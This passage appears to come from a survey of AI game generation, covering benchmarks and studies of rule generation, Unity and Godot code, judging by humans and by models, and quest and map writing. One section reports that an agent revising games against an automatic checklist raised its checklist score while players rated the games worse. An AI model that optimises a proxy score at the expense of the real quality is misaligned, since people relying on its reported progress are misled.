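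Nobody seems to have rerun ScriptDoctor on models from 2026. These models code so much better that most of the compilation failures have probably gone. It is unclear whether they also write rules that lead to interesting puzzles, and the search player's messages contain little information that would help them do so.

### GAVEL's search through board games

Earle and colleagues gave the model examples in its prompt. Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024), in *GAVEL*, trained a model on the description language first. They used 574 games from the Ludii collection for training and held back 14. They removed bracketed expressions such as `(board (square 10))` from a game's rules, one at a time, and trained CodeLlama-13b, a code model, to restore them. Training took about 40 hours on one graphics card.

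To invent a game, GAVEL cuts an expression out of a game the model hasn't trained on and has the model fill the gap. It then keeps or discards the result based on an automatic score. The search started from the 14 held-out games and ran for 500 rounds, producing nine new variants in each.

A variant that doesn't compile scores −3, and one without legal play scores −2. Random players then play 100 games. If one side wins far more often than the other, or if players rarely have a choice of moves, the variant scores −1. For the survivors, a stronger search player plays against itself and against a random player. Six measures come out of this, each between 0 and 1: balance between the players, the share of games without a draw, the share that finish, how often a player has a choice, how much of the board gets used, and how often the strong player beats the random one. The final score is their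 harmonic mean,

$$f=\frac{6}{\frac{1}{m_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{m_6}}.$$

This punishes a single bad weakness. With five perfect measures and one of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.85, while $f$ is 0.4.

To preserve variety, GAVEL sorts games into 1,600 cells according to properties such as how pieces capture, and a new game competes only with the one already in its cell. On average over three runs, the search filled 118 cells with games that passed the minimum tests. The same fine-tuned model without the search, given the same number of attempts, filled 89. GPT-4o, with all 14 starting games in its prompt and no training on Ludii, filled 85.

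Fine-tuning alone helped little more than putting 14 examples in a larger model's prompt, and most of GAVEL's advantage came from the search. Todd and colleagues did not combine GPT-4o with the search, which would have shown whether the fine-tuning was needed. GAVEL also filled more cells than GPT-4o (27 against 17) in regions that no existing Ludii game occupies, but three runs were too few to rule out chance.

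People who knew the Ludii collection well then tried the high-scoring games. Their favourite was a variant of *Yavalath*, a game from an earlier automatic system. *Yavalath* is played on a hexagonal board, and four in a row wins but three in a row loses. GAVEL raised both numbers by one and added the capture rule from *Go*, so players can break up a threatening line by surrounding pieces. Other variants had parts with no function, such as dice that no rule used. These parts don't affect play, so they don't affect the score either. Todd and colleagues stress that a high score alone is far from enough to make a game interesting, and they did not run a larger study with players.

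Unlike GAVEL, the system in *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2024) turns a plain-language description of a game into Ludii code. The model first writes a small grammar for the requested game. A parser then finds the valid part of each attempt and the symbols that could follow it, and the model continues from there. This clearly outperformed using the model's direct output, but the method only addresses whether the code is correct, not whether the game is good.

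### Does skill pay off?

GAVEL compares a strong player with a random one. *MORTAR* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of players and scores each game by how well its results rank them, since better players should generally beat worse ones in a game with some depth. GPT-4o-mini writes individual mechanics, such as summoning an ally, as Python functions rather than in a description language, and the system builds whole games around them. Only about 17% of the games it built worked.

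Five artificial players try each game: three search players that consider 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 continuations, one that moves at random and one that does nothing. The system compares their results with the expected order. Five players make ten pairs. If $C$ pairs finish in the expected order and $D$ in the reverse order, the score is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{10}.$$

In the game *AllyCraft*, the random player lost points and finished behind the player that did nothing. The other nine pairs were in the expected order, so $\tau=(9-1)/10=0.8$.

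Mortar also scores each mechanic by how much $\tau$ changes when the mechanic joins a game. To treat mechanics alike, it averages this change over every order in which they could have joined, and it counts $\tau$ as zero for any combination the system never built. Suppose a game with mechanic A alone has a $\tau$ of 0.2, a game with A and B has 0.6, and the system never built a game with B alone. B adds 0.4 if it joins second and 0 if it joins first, so it scores 0.2. A adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so it scores 0.4.

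Mortar starts every set of games from the mechanic under test, so no game without it exists for comparison. The formula treats those missing games as worthless, which favours the mechanic under test. A mediocre mechanic combined with good ones can therefore get credit that belongs to them.

Nasir and colleagues also compared their ranking with people's opinions. Participants played three pairs of generated games and picked the one in each pair that was more interesting, novel, fun, easy to understand or frustrating. Luo and colleagues report 14 participants. An earlier version of the study, the source of the votes below, had ten, with the same outcome. The total is the votes for the four good qualities minus the votes for frustrating.

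| Pair | $\tau$ | Players' total |
|---|---|---|
| *TreasureHunt* / *HuntBreakout* | 0.4 / 0.5 | 3 / 22 |
| *AllyCraft* / *CrystalCavernsCommander* | 0.8 / 0.3 | 17 / 6 |
| *MagneticProwess* / *HeroHunt* | 0.6 / 0.3 | 10 / 16 |

Players agreed with the automatic ranking in the first two pairs and reversed it in the third. Coin tosses would agree with the ranking in at least two of three pairs half the time, so this is weak support for the score. The sizes of the differences don't match either, since the pair with the smallest difference in $\tau$ had by far the largest in votes.

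The reversal was partly due to frustration. Five of the ten players found *MagneticProwess*, a Sokoban-like game with magnetic pulling, more frustrating than *HeroHunt*, and two found *HeroHunt* more frustrating. *HeroHunt* won by one vote each on interest, novelty and fun. Games that reward skill can also be harder to understand. *AllyCraft* had the highest $\tau$ of the six games, but only three players found it easier to understand than the other game in its pair, and four said neither was easy.

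A newer system, *PlayCraft* (2026), scores games by how much a player improves rather than by who wins. One agent plays browser games by looking at the screen, and another revises the games' code so that players improve more with practice. Luo and colleagues report that the player's gain between early and late attempts rose from 12.4 to 34.3 points at the highest skill setting, but nobody has tested whether people find the revised games more engaging.

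## Complete games from one prompt

A model has much less to write when it uses a game description language, because the interpreter already handles drawing, input and timing. To make a complete game in an ordinary programming language, the model also has to write the controls, the display, the menus and the code that decides when the game is over, and make these parts work together.

A model can make a game from one prompt in a single pass, where its first draft is the finished game, or as an agent that can run the game and fix it before delivering it. Claude Fable 5.2 made the shooter *Saltline* as an agent. Luo and colleagues' account of it comes from an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the model, and covers only one game, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

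### Ten thousand Unity scripts

Liu and Tatar (2026), in *Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes*, point out that nearly all demonstrations of language models writing games rely on a repair loop, which makes it hard to tell what the model could do by itself from what the loop fixed. They removed the loop and had models write one Unity script that would build a small playable scene around a goal, such as winning a race or sneaking past guards. They used 26 goals, for each of which people had already made a working Unity scene. The models got a written description of the goal but never saw the scene.

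Four open-weight models with 7 to 30 billion parameters wrote 10,400 scripts in July 2026's version of this test, and none compiled into a runnable scene. Averaged over all set-ups, the scripts ended up as follows:

| Outcome | Share of scripts |
|---|---|
| Failed a format check before compiling, for example by containing no code | 48% |
| Caused compiler errors | 32% |
| Compiled, but had no starting point from which Unity could build a scene | 20% |
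| Produced a runnable scene | 0% |

About 2,000 scripts compiled, but many only described how one object behaves and didn't place it in a scene. Liu and Tatar attribute this to the prompt, which didn't specify clearly enough what the script should do.

The paper's example of a compiler error comes from the stealth goal. Qwen3-Coder, the 30-billion-parameter model, wrote a plan with six components, including `PlayerStealthController` and `GuardAI`. It then wrote a script that attached these components to the player and the guards, but never wrote the components themselves. Unity has no component called `GuardAI`, so the compiler reported a missing type 31 times. The plan was sensible, since a stealth game needs guards that behave in some way. The human-made scenes use much simpler means, mostly basic movement and areas that detect when something enters them.

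Qwen3-Coder invented engine parts most often for rescue, exploration, survival and stealth goals. For capture goals, its errors were mostly missing brackets and semicolons. Liu and Tatar attribute this difference to the fact that a script can track who owns what in ordinary variables, while seeing and hiding depend on the engine. But they used only one scene per goal, and the ranking comes from one model.

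### The same model with clearer instructions

The zero is partly due to the prompt. Two months earlier, *Mage* (Liu and Tatar, 2026) tested the same Qwen3-Coder model on the same 26 goals, also without repair. Its prompt asked for a component named `GameBuilder` that creates the whole scene when the game starts, and it listed six rules for avoiding common Unity mistakes, such as deleting the old camera before adding a new one. Given a plain description of the goal, 80% of Qwen3-Coder's scripts ran, and the average across four models was 43%. The July study cites *Mage* as finding near-zero compilation, which is true of a few of *Mage*'s set-ups but not of this one.

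Here "ran" means only that the start-up code finished and Unity closed without crashing. Liu and Tatar also checked whether the generated code contained the events that lead to a win in the human-made scene, such as the player touching a box. On a scale from 0 to 1, all four models scored 0.12 with plain descriptions. Three of the 26 human-made scenes have no recorded path to a win, and the formula automatically scores these as 1. The lowest possible score is therefore 3/26, or 0.12, and the models got zero on the other 23 goals.

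That zero is also too harsh. Code matches only if it uses the same names as the human-made scene, and a model can't get those from a description alone. A working game with a `Hero` instead of a `Player` would fail to match. A fairer measure compares the kinds of Unity component in each scene, which have standard names. On that measure, the plain-description scenes scored between 0.19 and 0.43, so they still lacked much of what the human-made scenes contained. Liu and Tatar describe many of them as having a single object or empty start-up code.

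When the researchers gave the models a detailed structured description taken from the human-made scene, including its scripts, the scores for the path to a win rose to between 0.60 and 1.00. But only 14% to 21% of scripts ran, because the models wrote much more code and each addition could fail. The high scores partly reflect copying, since the description contained the names and logic.

Both studies tested small models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that couldn't see compiler messages, so the results don't represent the strongest current systems. *AAAWorld* (2026), which tests agents that build 3D browser games, is more representative. In its main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a game that loaded, started and ran without blocking errors in all 120 tasks. Browser games are probably easier for a model than Unity scenes, but an agent that can test its own work rarely delivers a game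 that doesn't start.

### Objects, rules and endings

*Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, still without the feedback that agents get. In the test, 14 models wrote 3,330 small games in Pygame, a Python library for 2D games. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 Max, but not the largest models from Anthropic or OpenAI's GPT-6 series. Each game had a specification several pages long that fixed everything from the window size to the restart key.

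A model wrote each game in a single pass, split into four requests that each produced one file. The files always came in the same order: the game's state, its rules, its graphics and the main program. The model could not change a finished file, and nobody ran the code between requests. All models ran with reasoning mode off.

Cai and colleagues then ran the games and had a language model check the requirements one by one. The average scores on the 15 basic games, out of 100, were:

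| Part of the specification | Score |
|---|---|
| Objects and their properties | 80.8 |
| Change over time | 65.8 |
| Player's controls | 63.8 |
| Rules and mechanisms | 45.7 |
| Goals and end conditions | 44.1 |

The models could put a snake, some food and a score on the screen much more reliably than they could make the snake die at the right moment. The score for rules doesn't mean that they got fewer than half of the rules right, however. For each part $j$, the formula is

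$$C_j=100\max\left(0,\; r_j-\frac{p_j}{3}\right),$$

where $r_j$ is the share of requirements the game meets and $p_j$, from 0 to 3, is how seriously the game departs from the specification by adding or changing mechanisms. A game that meets 80% of its rules but has one mild departure gets $100\times(0.8-0.33)$, or about 47. An average of 46 could therefore come from games that follow most of the rules and add something unwanted, or from games that miss more than half.

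About 38% of the basic games failed a five-second test run. Making games that run well and following the specification were fairly separate abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's games almost always ran (99 out of 100) but scored 58 for following the specification, while Qwen3.8 Max's scored 73 on both. Of the 387 games that passed every technical check, 87 scored below 60 for following the specification.

The automatic judge seems adequate for this purpose. Human raters scored some of the same requirements on the same scale, and over 243 games their scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the judge's, where 1 would mean the same order. Replacing the judge, a Qwen model, with GPT-5.6 Sol reversed 6 of 27 comparisons between a Qwen game and an OpenAI game. Those reversals are a problem for ranking two similar models, but they hardly matter for a gap of 35 points between objects and rules.

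### Following the request or remembering the game

A model asked for a famous game such as Snake, *Tetris* or *Space Invaders* might write the standard version and leave out the prompt's changes. To test this, Cai and colleagues made nine variants of each game. Each variant has a complete specification and changes one thing, such as a speed, a map or the condition for losing. Six models wrote all the variants, giving 90 model-game pairs.

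If the models were reproducing familiar games, one would expect the variants to score lower. They scored lower in 47 pairs and higher in 43, with a median difference of −2.27 points. If either result were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four. Overall, three of the six models did slightly worse on the variants and three did slightly better.

This is only weak evidence against recall, because Cai and colleagues had already changed the basic games from their familiar versions to discourage copying. In their basic Snake, a snake that leaves through the top comes back at the bottom, while the left and right walls kill it. The test therefore compares one unusual Snake with nine others. If a model's tendency to reproduce ordinary Snake caused errors, it would lower both scores.

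The overall score is also too coarse to detect one ignored change. Each of the five parts in the table above counts for a tenth of it. If the rules part has ten requirements and the model misses only the one that the variant changed, it loses ten points on that part and one point overall. If the judge also marks the old rule as a mild departure, the overall loss rises to about four points. A median difference of the size that Cai and colleagues found could therefore come from chance or from a model that ignored every changed rule.

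In another experiment from the same study, three models wrote the 15 basic games once from a minimal description, with little more than the type of game, the controls and the objective, and once from the full specification. Both versions were judged against the full specification. The average overall score was 50.6 with the minimal description and 68.6 with the full one, so the models did use the extra detail. With the minimal description, they had to fill the gaps with their own idea of the game, but some of the 50.6 points have nothing to do with the rules, since the score also counts code quality and whether the program starts. Adding a checklist of required behaviours to the full specification made no difference on average.

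These results make it unlikely that models write out a stored game and ignore the prompt. They are still compatible with a model starting from its usual Snake and changing what the prompt specifies. That may be a good way to write Snake, but it would explain why details get lost. For example, when a four-square snake turns in a tight circle, its head always moves into the square its tail is leaving. The specification allows this, but a program that checks for collisions before moving the tail would end the game, and a player would notice the error only by trying the move. A clearer test would include ordinary Snake as a comparison and score only the rules that differ.

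### From 41 to 68 in three months

Agents that can repair their games have improved quickly. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) gives agents 140 tasks in the open-source game engine Godot, from platform games to visual novels. For each task, the agent gets a written description and has to deliver a complete project and recorded inputs that demonstrate the game. A program replays these inputs, and a model that can process images scores the footage against criteria the agent never sees.

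*RSIGame* (2026) gives the formula for the score:

$$Q=\text{BUILD}\times(0.15M+0.35D+0.15V+0.35A).$$

BUILD is 1 if the game is playable and 0 otherwise. $M$ is for the core mechanics, $D$ for the amount and depth of content, $V$ for whether the display makes clear what is happening, and $A$ for art and presentation. A game with perfect mechanics and a perfectly clear display, but only one bare level, would score just over 30 out of 100.

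The best agent in June, Claude Opus 4.7 working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, scored 41.46, with 55 for mechanics and 37 for art. GPT-5.5 came second with 39.49, and the weakest of the seven, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 2.15. By September the leaderboard in Luo and colleagues' survey had 16 entries, and Claude Opus 5 with a high reasoning setting had scored 68.44, 27 points above the best June score.

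Progress has probably continued. In *Recursive Game Creator* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 71.26 unaided and 77.89 after three rounds with a system that made it play and revise its games. Both scores come from a selection of 45 tasks, so they can't be placed on the same leaderboard. Action games gained the most from revision, but they scored below GPT-6 Astra's unaided result in the first two rounds and passed it only in the third.

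*GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a separate test of 15 models, shows a similar pace of improvement within one company's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7.9 points higher than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 scored 79.7, which was 9.8 points higher than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 passed more than 80% of the events the test checked, while the lowest-ranked model passed fewer than half.

However, Opus 5 can score about 80, 68, 50 or 30 out of 100, depending on the test. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) based 247 tasks on 41 existing Godot games, so that there was a working game to compare with. Opus 5 was again the best of six models, but it scored only 50.38 when building a game from a short brief. It also did best at repairing games and at moving them from Godot to Unity. Human players in *AAAWorld* rated its games at 29% to 35% of the quality of a commercial game.

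Luo, Wang and colleagues found that the judge in GameCraft-Bench scored the same footage consistently but was slightly too lenient on content and presentation, which make up 70% of the total score. The agent also chooses what to demonstrate, so the judge doesn't see any level or menu that the agent leaves out. This might matter more as agents learn to make better demonstrations.

### People play first, then judge

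*AAAWorld* used human judges to evaluate whole games. Its pool contains 1,001 commercial Steam games, and the main study used 135 of them. Each prompt names one commercial game and its genre, and asks for an original 3D game that borrows only the core gameplay, with new characters, levels, art and code. The model must therefore know from its training how the named game plays. It works as an agent, without asking the user anything, and builds the game with Three.js, a browser library for 3D graphics.

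Judging follows a fixed procedure:

1. A rater reads a description of the commercial game and watches a video of it.
2. The rater plays the generated game, without knowing which model made it. The software records the screen and the inputs.
3. The rater states what percentage of the commercial game's quality the generated one reaches, in steps of five. Below 50 means clearly worse than similar games, 50 to 74 means a recognisable game with clear gaps, and 75 or more means close to the original within the scope of a single scene.
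4. The rater also grades stability, playability, visual quality and how well the game responds to actions.

The team calls the percentage "reference attainment". For each model, the team averages the ratings of each game, then averages across games, counting any game that failed the technical checks as zero. It chose 63 raters from more than a thousand volunteers, and every game got at least ten ratings.

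The tasks came in three tiers, and the weaker models dropped out after each one. A further 15 tasks formed a separate challenge group, which the team later also gave to newer models. All the results in this table used OpenCode, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands:

| Model | Easy (30 tasks) | Medium (40) | Hard (50) | Challenge (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | | 48.1 |
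| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.9 | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | | | 45.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.6 | 48.2 | 42.7 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | | | | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.2 | 35.2 | | |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13.7 | | | |

The best model in each group scored between 43% and 48%, just below the point on the raters' scale where a game counts as recognisable with clear gaps. When the team compared the same models on the same tiers, games modelled on AAA games (big-budget productions from large studios) scored only about three points lower than the rest.

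The *AAAWorld* raters compared one scene with a video, and half of their sessions lasted 73 seconds or less, so their scores don't show that the agents made almost half of a commercial game. Such a short session mostly covers the opening, which agents do best. In *GameRecreationBench* (2026), agents played 100 existing games and then rebuilt them. They reproduced much of what the opening shows, but most of the points they lost were for behaviour missing entirely from their versions. The *AAAWorld* scores would probably have been lower if the raters had played for an hour.

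The tier names aren't very informative either. The team sorted tasks by how well an earlier model's games had done on an automatic checklist, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the medium tier than on the easy one. The ranking of models also changed between groups of tasks. GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5.5 on all three tiers, though its lead on the hard tier could have been due to chance. However, Opus 5.5 won 11 of the 15 challenge tasks.

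### One prompt, several games

The same prompt can lead to different games, partly because of the program around the model. *AAAWorld* gave GPT-6 Astra the challenge tasks in five different coding programs, and its average ranged from 32% to 42%, about the same gap as between Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2. For a strategy game modelled on *Total War: Three Kingdoms*, the model built a continuous map of hexagons in one program and separate tiles with labelled territories in another. Both versions passed the technical checks.

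Models differed in what they showed players first. For a game modelled on the zoo simulator *Planet Zoo*, GPT-6 Astra's version opened with enclosures that already had animals in them, while Opus 5.5's opened with an empty plot, a path and some building tools. Raters preferred the empty plot.

Quality also varies when the same model gets the same prompt again. Cai and colleagues had each model write every basic game three times. Each model's average over all 15 games was similar across the three runs, but its scores for a single game could differ widely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same each time on some games and very differently on others. Someone who wants one particular game should therefore generate several versions and pick the best, even if the model's average is stable. The scores measure only quality, so three equally good games could still be nearly identical. Neither study has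 a measure of diversity like the ones for levels.

### What a checklist misses

*AAAWorld* also scored every game automatically. An agent running GPT-6 Astra opened each game in a browser, confirmed that it started, and went through 41 checks worth 100 points in total. Over the 979 games that people rated, the average automatic score was 85 and the average human score was 40. That gap matters less than how weakly the two rankings agreed. Their rank correlation was 0.174, so a higher automatic score is only weak evidence that people will prefer a game.

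Noise in the human ratings can't explain this weak correlation. The team estimated the reliability of the averaged ratings at 0.73, so a perfect predictor would still reach a correlation of about 0.85 (the square root of the reliability). The correlation is weak partly because most games got nearly full automatic scores. Among the 715 games that scored at least 80, it was 0.025. The checks for loading, drawing something on the screen and getting from the menu into play are worth 40 points together, and almost every game that starts will pass them.

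The checks also test whether something happens, not how good it is. One tests whether the keys respond and another whether they have different effects. In a racing game that GPT-6 Astra modelled on *Need for Speed Unbound*, the left and right keys were reversed. Such a game could still earn the points for both checks, but any player would notice the mistake within seconds. In a task based on the brawling game *Gang Beasts*, Opus 5.5 got the higher automatic score, but players rated GPT-6 Astra higher.

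This seems to contradict the correlation of 0.78 in *Spec2Game*, but the judges had different tasks in the two studies. In *Spec2Game*, the human raters and the model both checked whether a game met a stated requirement, such as a snake dying when it hits the left wall. In *AAAWorld*, the model checked functions, while the people judged the game as a whole. A language model can be a decent substitute for a person when checking a stated requirement. When Cai and colleagues compared scores for visual quality and feedback to the player, the correlation was only 0.56.

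The choice of weights is another source of disagreement. *AAAWorld* calculated how much each of the four grades contributed to the overall rating. Playability counted most, with a weight of 1.74 per point, compared with 1.14 for visual quality. Games that looked good but played badly were rated slightly below average for their task, and ugly games that played well were rated slightly above. GameCraft-Bench gives art more than twice the weight of mechanics, so its ranking might not match players' preferences.

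To get closer to human judgment, the team trained a model on recordings of people playing and the players' ratings. On games it hadn't seen, its scores were off by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 24.8 for GPT-6 Astra without such training. But it ranked the games only about as well as GPT-6 Astra did, with a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.383, compared with 0.381. The training seems to have taught the model how strictly people score, but little about which games they prefer.

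### Revising by report or by player

A weak measure does more damage when an agent tries to improve its score on it. *AAAWorld* took the 30 games that GPT-6 Astra had built for the challenge tasks in two coding programs and had the model revise each one three times, with four kinds of instruction. The model received either general requests to add content, test and polish, the full automatic report with the failed checks, short notes from at least three experienced developers, or the players' ratings and a summary of their comments. Players rated the games again after each round.

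| Instruction | Change in human rating | Change in automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| General requests | −0.25 | +2.30 |
| Automatic report | −3.35 | +3.97 |
| Developers' notes | +3.21 | +2.51 |
| Players' feedback | +5.06 | +2.93 |

The automatic report raised the automatic score the most and was the only instruction that clearly made the games worse for players. While fixing what the report listed, the agent damaged things that the report didn't cover. In 88 cases, a game had started with a decent grade on one of the four qualities. After three rounds of revision, 28 of these had dropped below that level with automatic reports, compared with 8 with players' feedback.

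People gave feedback on things the checklist didn't cover. In the racing game, the agent fixed the steering and added direction signs. A game modelled on the rhythm game *Thumper* was initially rated 31.8%. After feedback from developers, it had a four-step tutorial that waits for the player to press a key at the right moment, and was rated 47.3%. After feedback from players, it had a timing gauge and a bright ring for each hit, and was rated 41.4%.

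Some of the advantage of players' feedback comes from how the team measured it. Of the 420 ratings in the last round, 159 came from people who had given feedback on an earlier version of the same game, and they may have been pleased to see their suggestions taken up. Without their ratings, the lead over the automatic report shrank from 8.9 to 3.7 points in one coding program and from 7.9 to 5.0 in the other. Players' feedback still led in both, but the experiment used only one model and 15 tasks.

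The result also affects how to interpret the gains in *Recursive Game Creator*, whose three rounds of revision added more than five points on GameCraft-Bench. An automatic judge assigned the scores from footage of the game, which provides more information than a browser checklist, but nobody has shown that players would prefer the third version to the first.

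## Quests and game worlds written before play

A search player can test a level or a set of rules, but no solver can check the prose that makes up most of a quest. A designer can read the quest and correct it before release, which isn't possible with text that a model writes during play. But many errors in a branching quest are hard to spot by reading.

### Three replies from an innkeeper

Suppose someone has been opening a town's river gate for smugglers, and the player has to find out who. The culprit is Odra, the gatekeeper. The player should learn this late in the quest from her logbook, which shows that she was on duty the night the boats came in. Before that, the player can question an innkeeper:

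| The player asks | The innkeeper replies |
|---|---|
| who keeps the gate | "Odra does, and her father did before her." |
| whether anyone has come into money | "Odra has. Smugglers pay on time." |
| whether anyone was away that night | "Odra was. Her sister got married upriver." |

Each reply reads well. The first causes no problems. The second gives away the ending, so the player has to look for a logbook that proves what they already know. The third contradicts the logbook. It could work as a lie, but then the player will want to confront the innkeeper, and the quest may have no scene for that.

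A conversation with three choices at each of four points has 81 routes and 120 replies if the branches never rejoin. A designer who follows one route reads four of those replies. Checking the rest is easier if each reply has two notes, one listing the facts it states and the other listing what the player must already have found. The notes for the innkeeper's second reply would list "Odra is guilty" as a fact but would not list the logbook as a requirement, so a simple program could flag the reply.

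Weir and colleagues turned this problem into a test in 2024, called KNUDGE, which uses branching dialogue from the commercial role-playing game *The Outer Worlds*. As Luo and colleagues describe it, a model gets a specification of the quest, facts about the characters and the game's lore (the background of its world), and has to write a dialogue tree that fits them all. A false reply breaks the lore, but a tree whose replies are all true can still fail the quest by leaving something out. If no branch mentions the logbook, for example, the player may never find it.

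Weir and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models given worked examples in the prompt. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. Fine-tuning can teach a model how quest-givers talk, as it did for GPT-2 in 2021, but both kinds of model need the facts of a new quest in the input. Evaluation on KNUDGE covers only the text and does not involve running the quest.

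Other systems get more of the structure from outside the dialogue. According to Luo and colleagues, SceneCraft (2023) starts from an author's goals for each scene, and NarrativeGenie (2024) first builds a graph of which story events must come before others. For the smuggling quest, such a graph would put the logbook before the accusation and leave the order of the other conversations open.

### A game world in fourteen requests

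*From World-Gen to Quest-Line* (Borawski, Szulc and colleagues, April 2026) describes a pipeline for role-playing games that ran on GPT-5 without examples or fine-tuning. It uses records instead of a graph. The model returns every piece of content as JSON, a text format for labelled data that other programs can read. Each new request includes the records from earlier stages, which are the model's only memory of them.

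1. **World.** From a genre or theme, the model writes a main city, its surroundings, important buildings and political groups.
2. **Other characters.** One request produces ten characters, with traits, skills, flaws, secrets and their relations to each other.
3. **Player character.** The model gets the world and some of the characters, and writes a hero who already has ties to them.
4. **Campaign.** One request produces ten short quests, each with a quest-giver, objectives and links to other quests.
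5. **Expanded quests.** Ten separate requests turn the outlines into full quests with dialogue, choices and consequences.

In one run, the city was Marinth Vell, and its characters included Isha Brinehand, who runs the dockers' union. Her record lists a conflict with a captain, Sorev Katch, and a secret, which is that she shelters a deserter under a false name. The hero's record lists her as his mentor. She gives him the first quest, to repair a chainlift and meet Katch. In the expanded version, she sends him up a tower to find out why a beacon is sounding under a clear sky.

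The records prevent some contradictions, because the prompt includes Isha's name, job and enemies when the model writes her dialogue. But a prompt to expand a quest contains only the world, the characters, the hero and the outline of that quest, not any dialogue the model has already written for the other nine. Isha could confess in the third quest to sheltering the deserter and deny it in the fifth, and both would fit her record. The printed example also doesn't specify when the player may learn a secret, so the innkeeper's mistake is possible here too.

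Expanding a quest can even change its outline. In the campaign record, the hero must "meet" Katch, but in the expanded quest he must "report findings to" Katch. The change is harmless, but the model planned the other quests around the original objective.

### Scores from the people who built it

Borawski and colleagues ran the pipeline 20 times and rated a sample of the results from 1 to 5. Completeness means a record has all its required fields in usable form, and usability means a designer could use the content with little rewriting.

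| Content | Completeness | Consistency | Coherence | Diversity | Usability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.60 |
| Other characters | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.28 |
| Player character | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.20 |
| Campaign quests | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.16 |
| Expanded quests | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.12 |

Borawski and colleagues conclude that quality didn't fall much as the story grew. Consistency and coherence held up, but completeness fell from 5.0 to 3.6. The program that reads the records failed most often on expanded quests, which have the most complicated format. When it failed, it saved the raw text so a designer could recover the content by hand. The low usability of the campaign quests matters less because they are meant to be outlines.

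The study says in one place that the judges were four graduate students who had helped build the pipeline, and in another that a single evaluator gave the ratings. The ratings fit a single evaluator better. All 25 are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each were the average of five whole-number scores. If four judges had each scored every item, the number of scores behind each rating would be divisible by four. Each cell in the table therefore probably averages five scores, perhaps one person's ratings of five runs.

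Borawski and colleagues set out to learn whether generating in stages beats a single prompt, but they never tested a single prompt. GPT-5 might have written equally consistent quests in one long reply. They also did not compare GPT-5 with another model. The ratings do suggest that a general-purpose model can fill in a whole role-playing campaign without obvious collapse.

The evidence that working in stages helps the designer is slightly better. RPGAgent (2026) also produces a story, scenes, rules and code in turn, and the designer can edit the result of each step. Luo and colleagues report that 18 people who tried both RPGAgent and an ordinary GPT assistant with the same artwork rated RPGAgent higher for user experience and support for creativity. These ratings don't measure whether the stories were better.

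### Putting a story on a map

*Word2World* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024) had a model write a story and then extract the characters, the goals and a list of tiles from it. The model laid out the terrain in tiles, then placed the characters and objects in a separate request. A program deleted duplicate characters and made the rows equal in length. A path-finding program tested whether the player could reach every objective, and the model used the results to improve the map over three rounds.

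Nine of ten worlds were playable by this test, compared with six of ten with a single round. Maps that the model drew directly from the story, without the extraction steps, did poorly. The results date from spring 2024, when the best models tested were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and are based on only ten runs per set-up.

The path test covers little of the story. In the printed example, an archer must rally scattered tribes, decipher ancient texts and sabotage a sorceress's outposts. But Word2World uses the same rules for every story. The artificial player can only move, pick things up and hit enemies, so rallying a tribe presumably means walking to a particular square.

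*Word2Minecraft* (Huang, Nasir and colleagues, 2025) moved the method into *Minecraft*. The main map represents the whole story. For objectives such as escaping a maze, surviving waves of enemies or collecting items, the system builds a separate submap, which the player enters through a portal. It also enlarges objects such as houses, which took up a single square in Word2World, but the enlarged objects sometimes block a path.

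Huang and colleagues tested whether the maps conveyed their stories by showing 17 people a short story and two top-down pictures of maps, one based on that story and the other on a different story with a similar setting. For submaps, people read one objective and the relevant part of the story, then chose between two submaps made for different objectives. All the maps came from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Question | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
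|---|---|---|
| Main map, forest | 10 of 17 | 8.5 |
| Main map, desert | 8 of 17 | 8.5 |
| Submap, forest | 14 of 17 | 8.5 |
| Submap, desert | 14 of 17 | 8.5 |
| Which of three maps shares a story with this one? | 10 of 17 | 5.7 |

People did no better than guessing on the desert main map, and guessing would produce ten or more correct answers on the forest map almost a third of the time. They did much better on the submaps, where guessing would produce fourteen or more correct answers less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that a submap is easier to match because it shows one objective rather than a whole story. The task may also have been easier because people could match a recognisable layout, such as a maze, to the objective without recognising anything from the story. With one question of each type, the result also depends heavily on which maps the researchers picked.

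The last row shows some agreement between maps made from the same story. The score, 10 correct answers out of 17, is the same as for the forest map, but with three options, guessing would produce a score this high only about 3% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also compared the model with an evolutionary search, an older kind of generator guided by a quality score. They measured enjoyment as the average walking distance from the start to the objectives.

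| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playable maps | 83% | 87% | 100% |
| Average distance to an objective | 22.4 | 10.1 | 33.4 |
| Share of squares that block the player | 18% | 14% | 40% |

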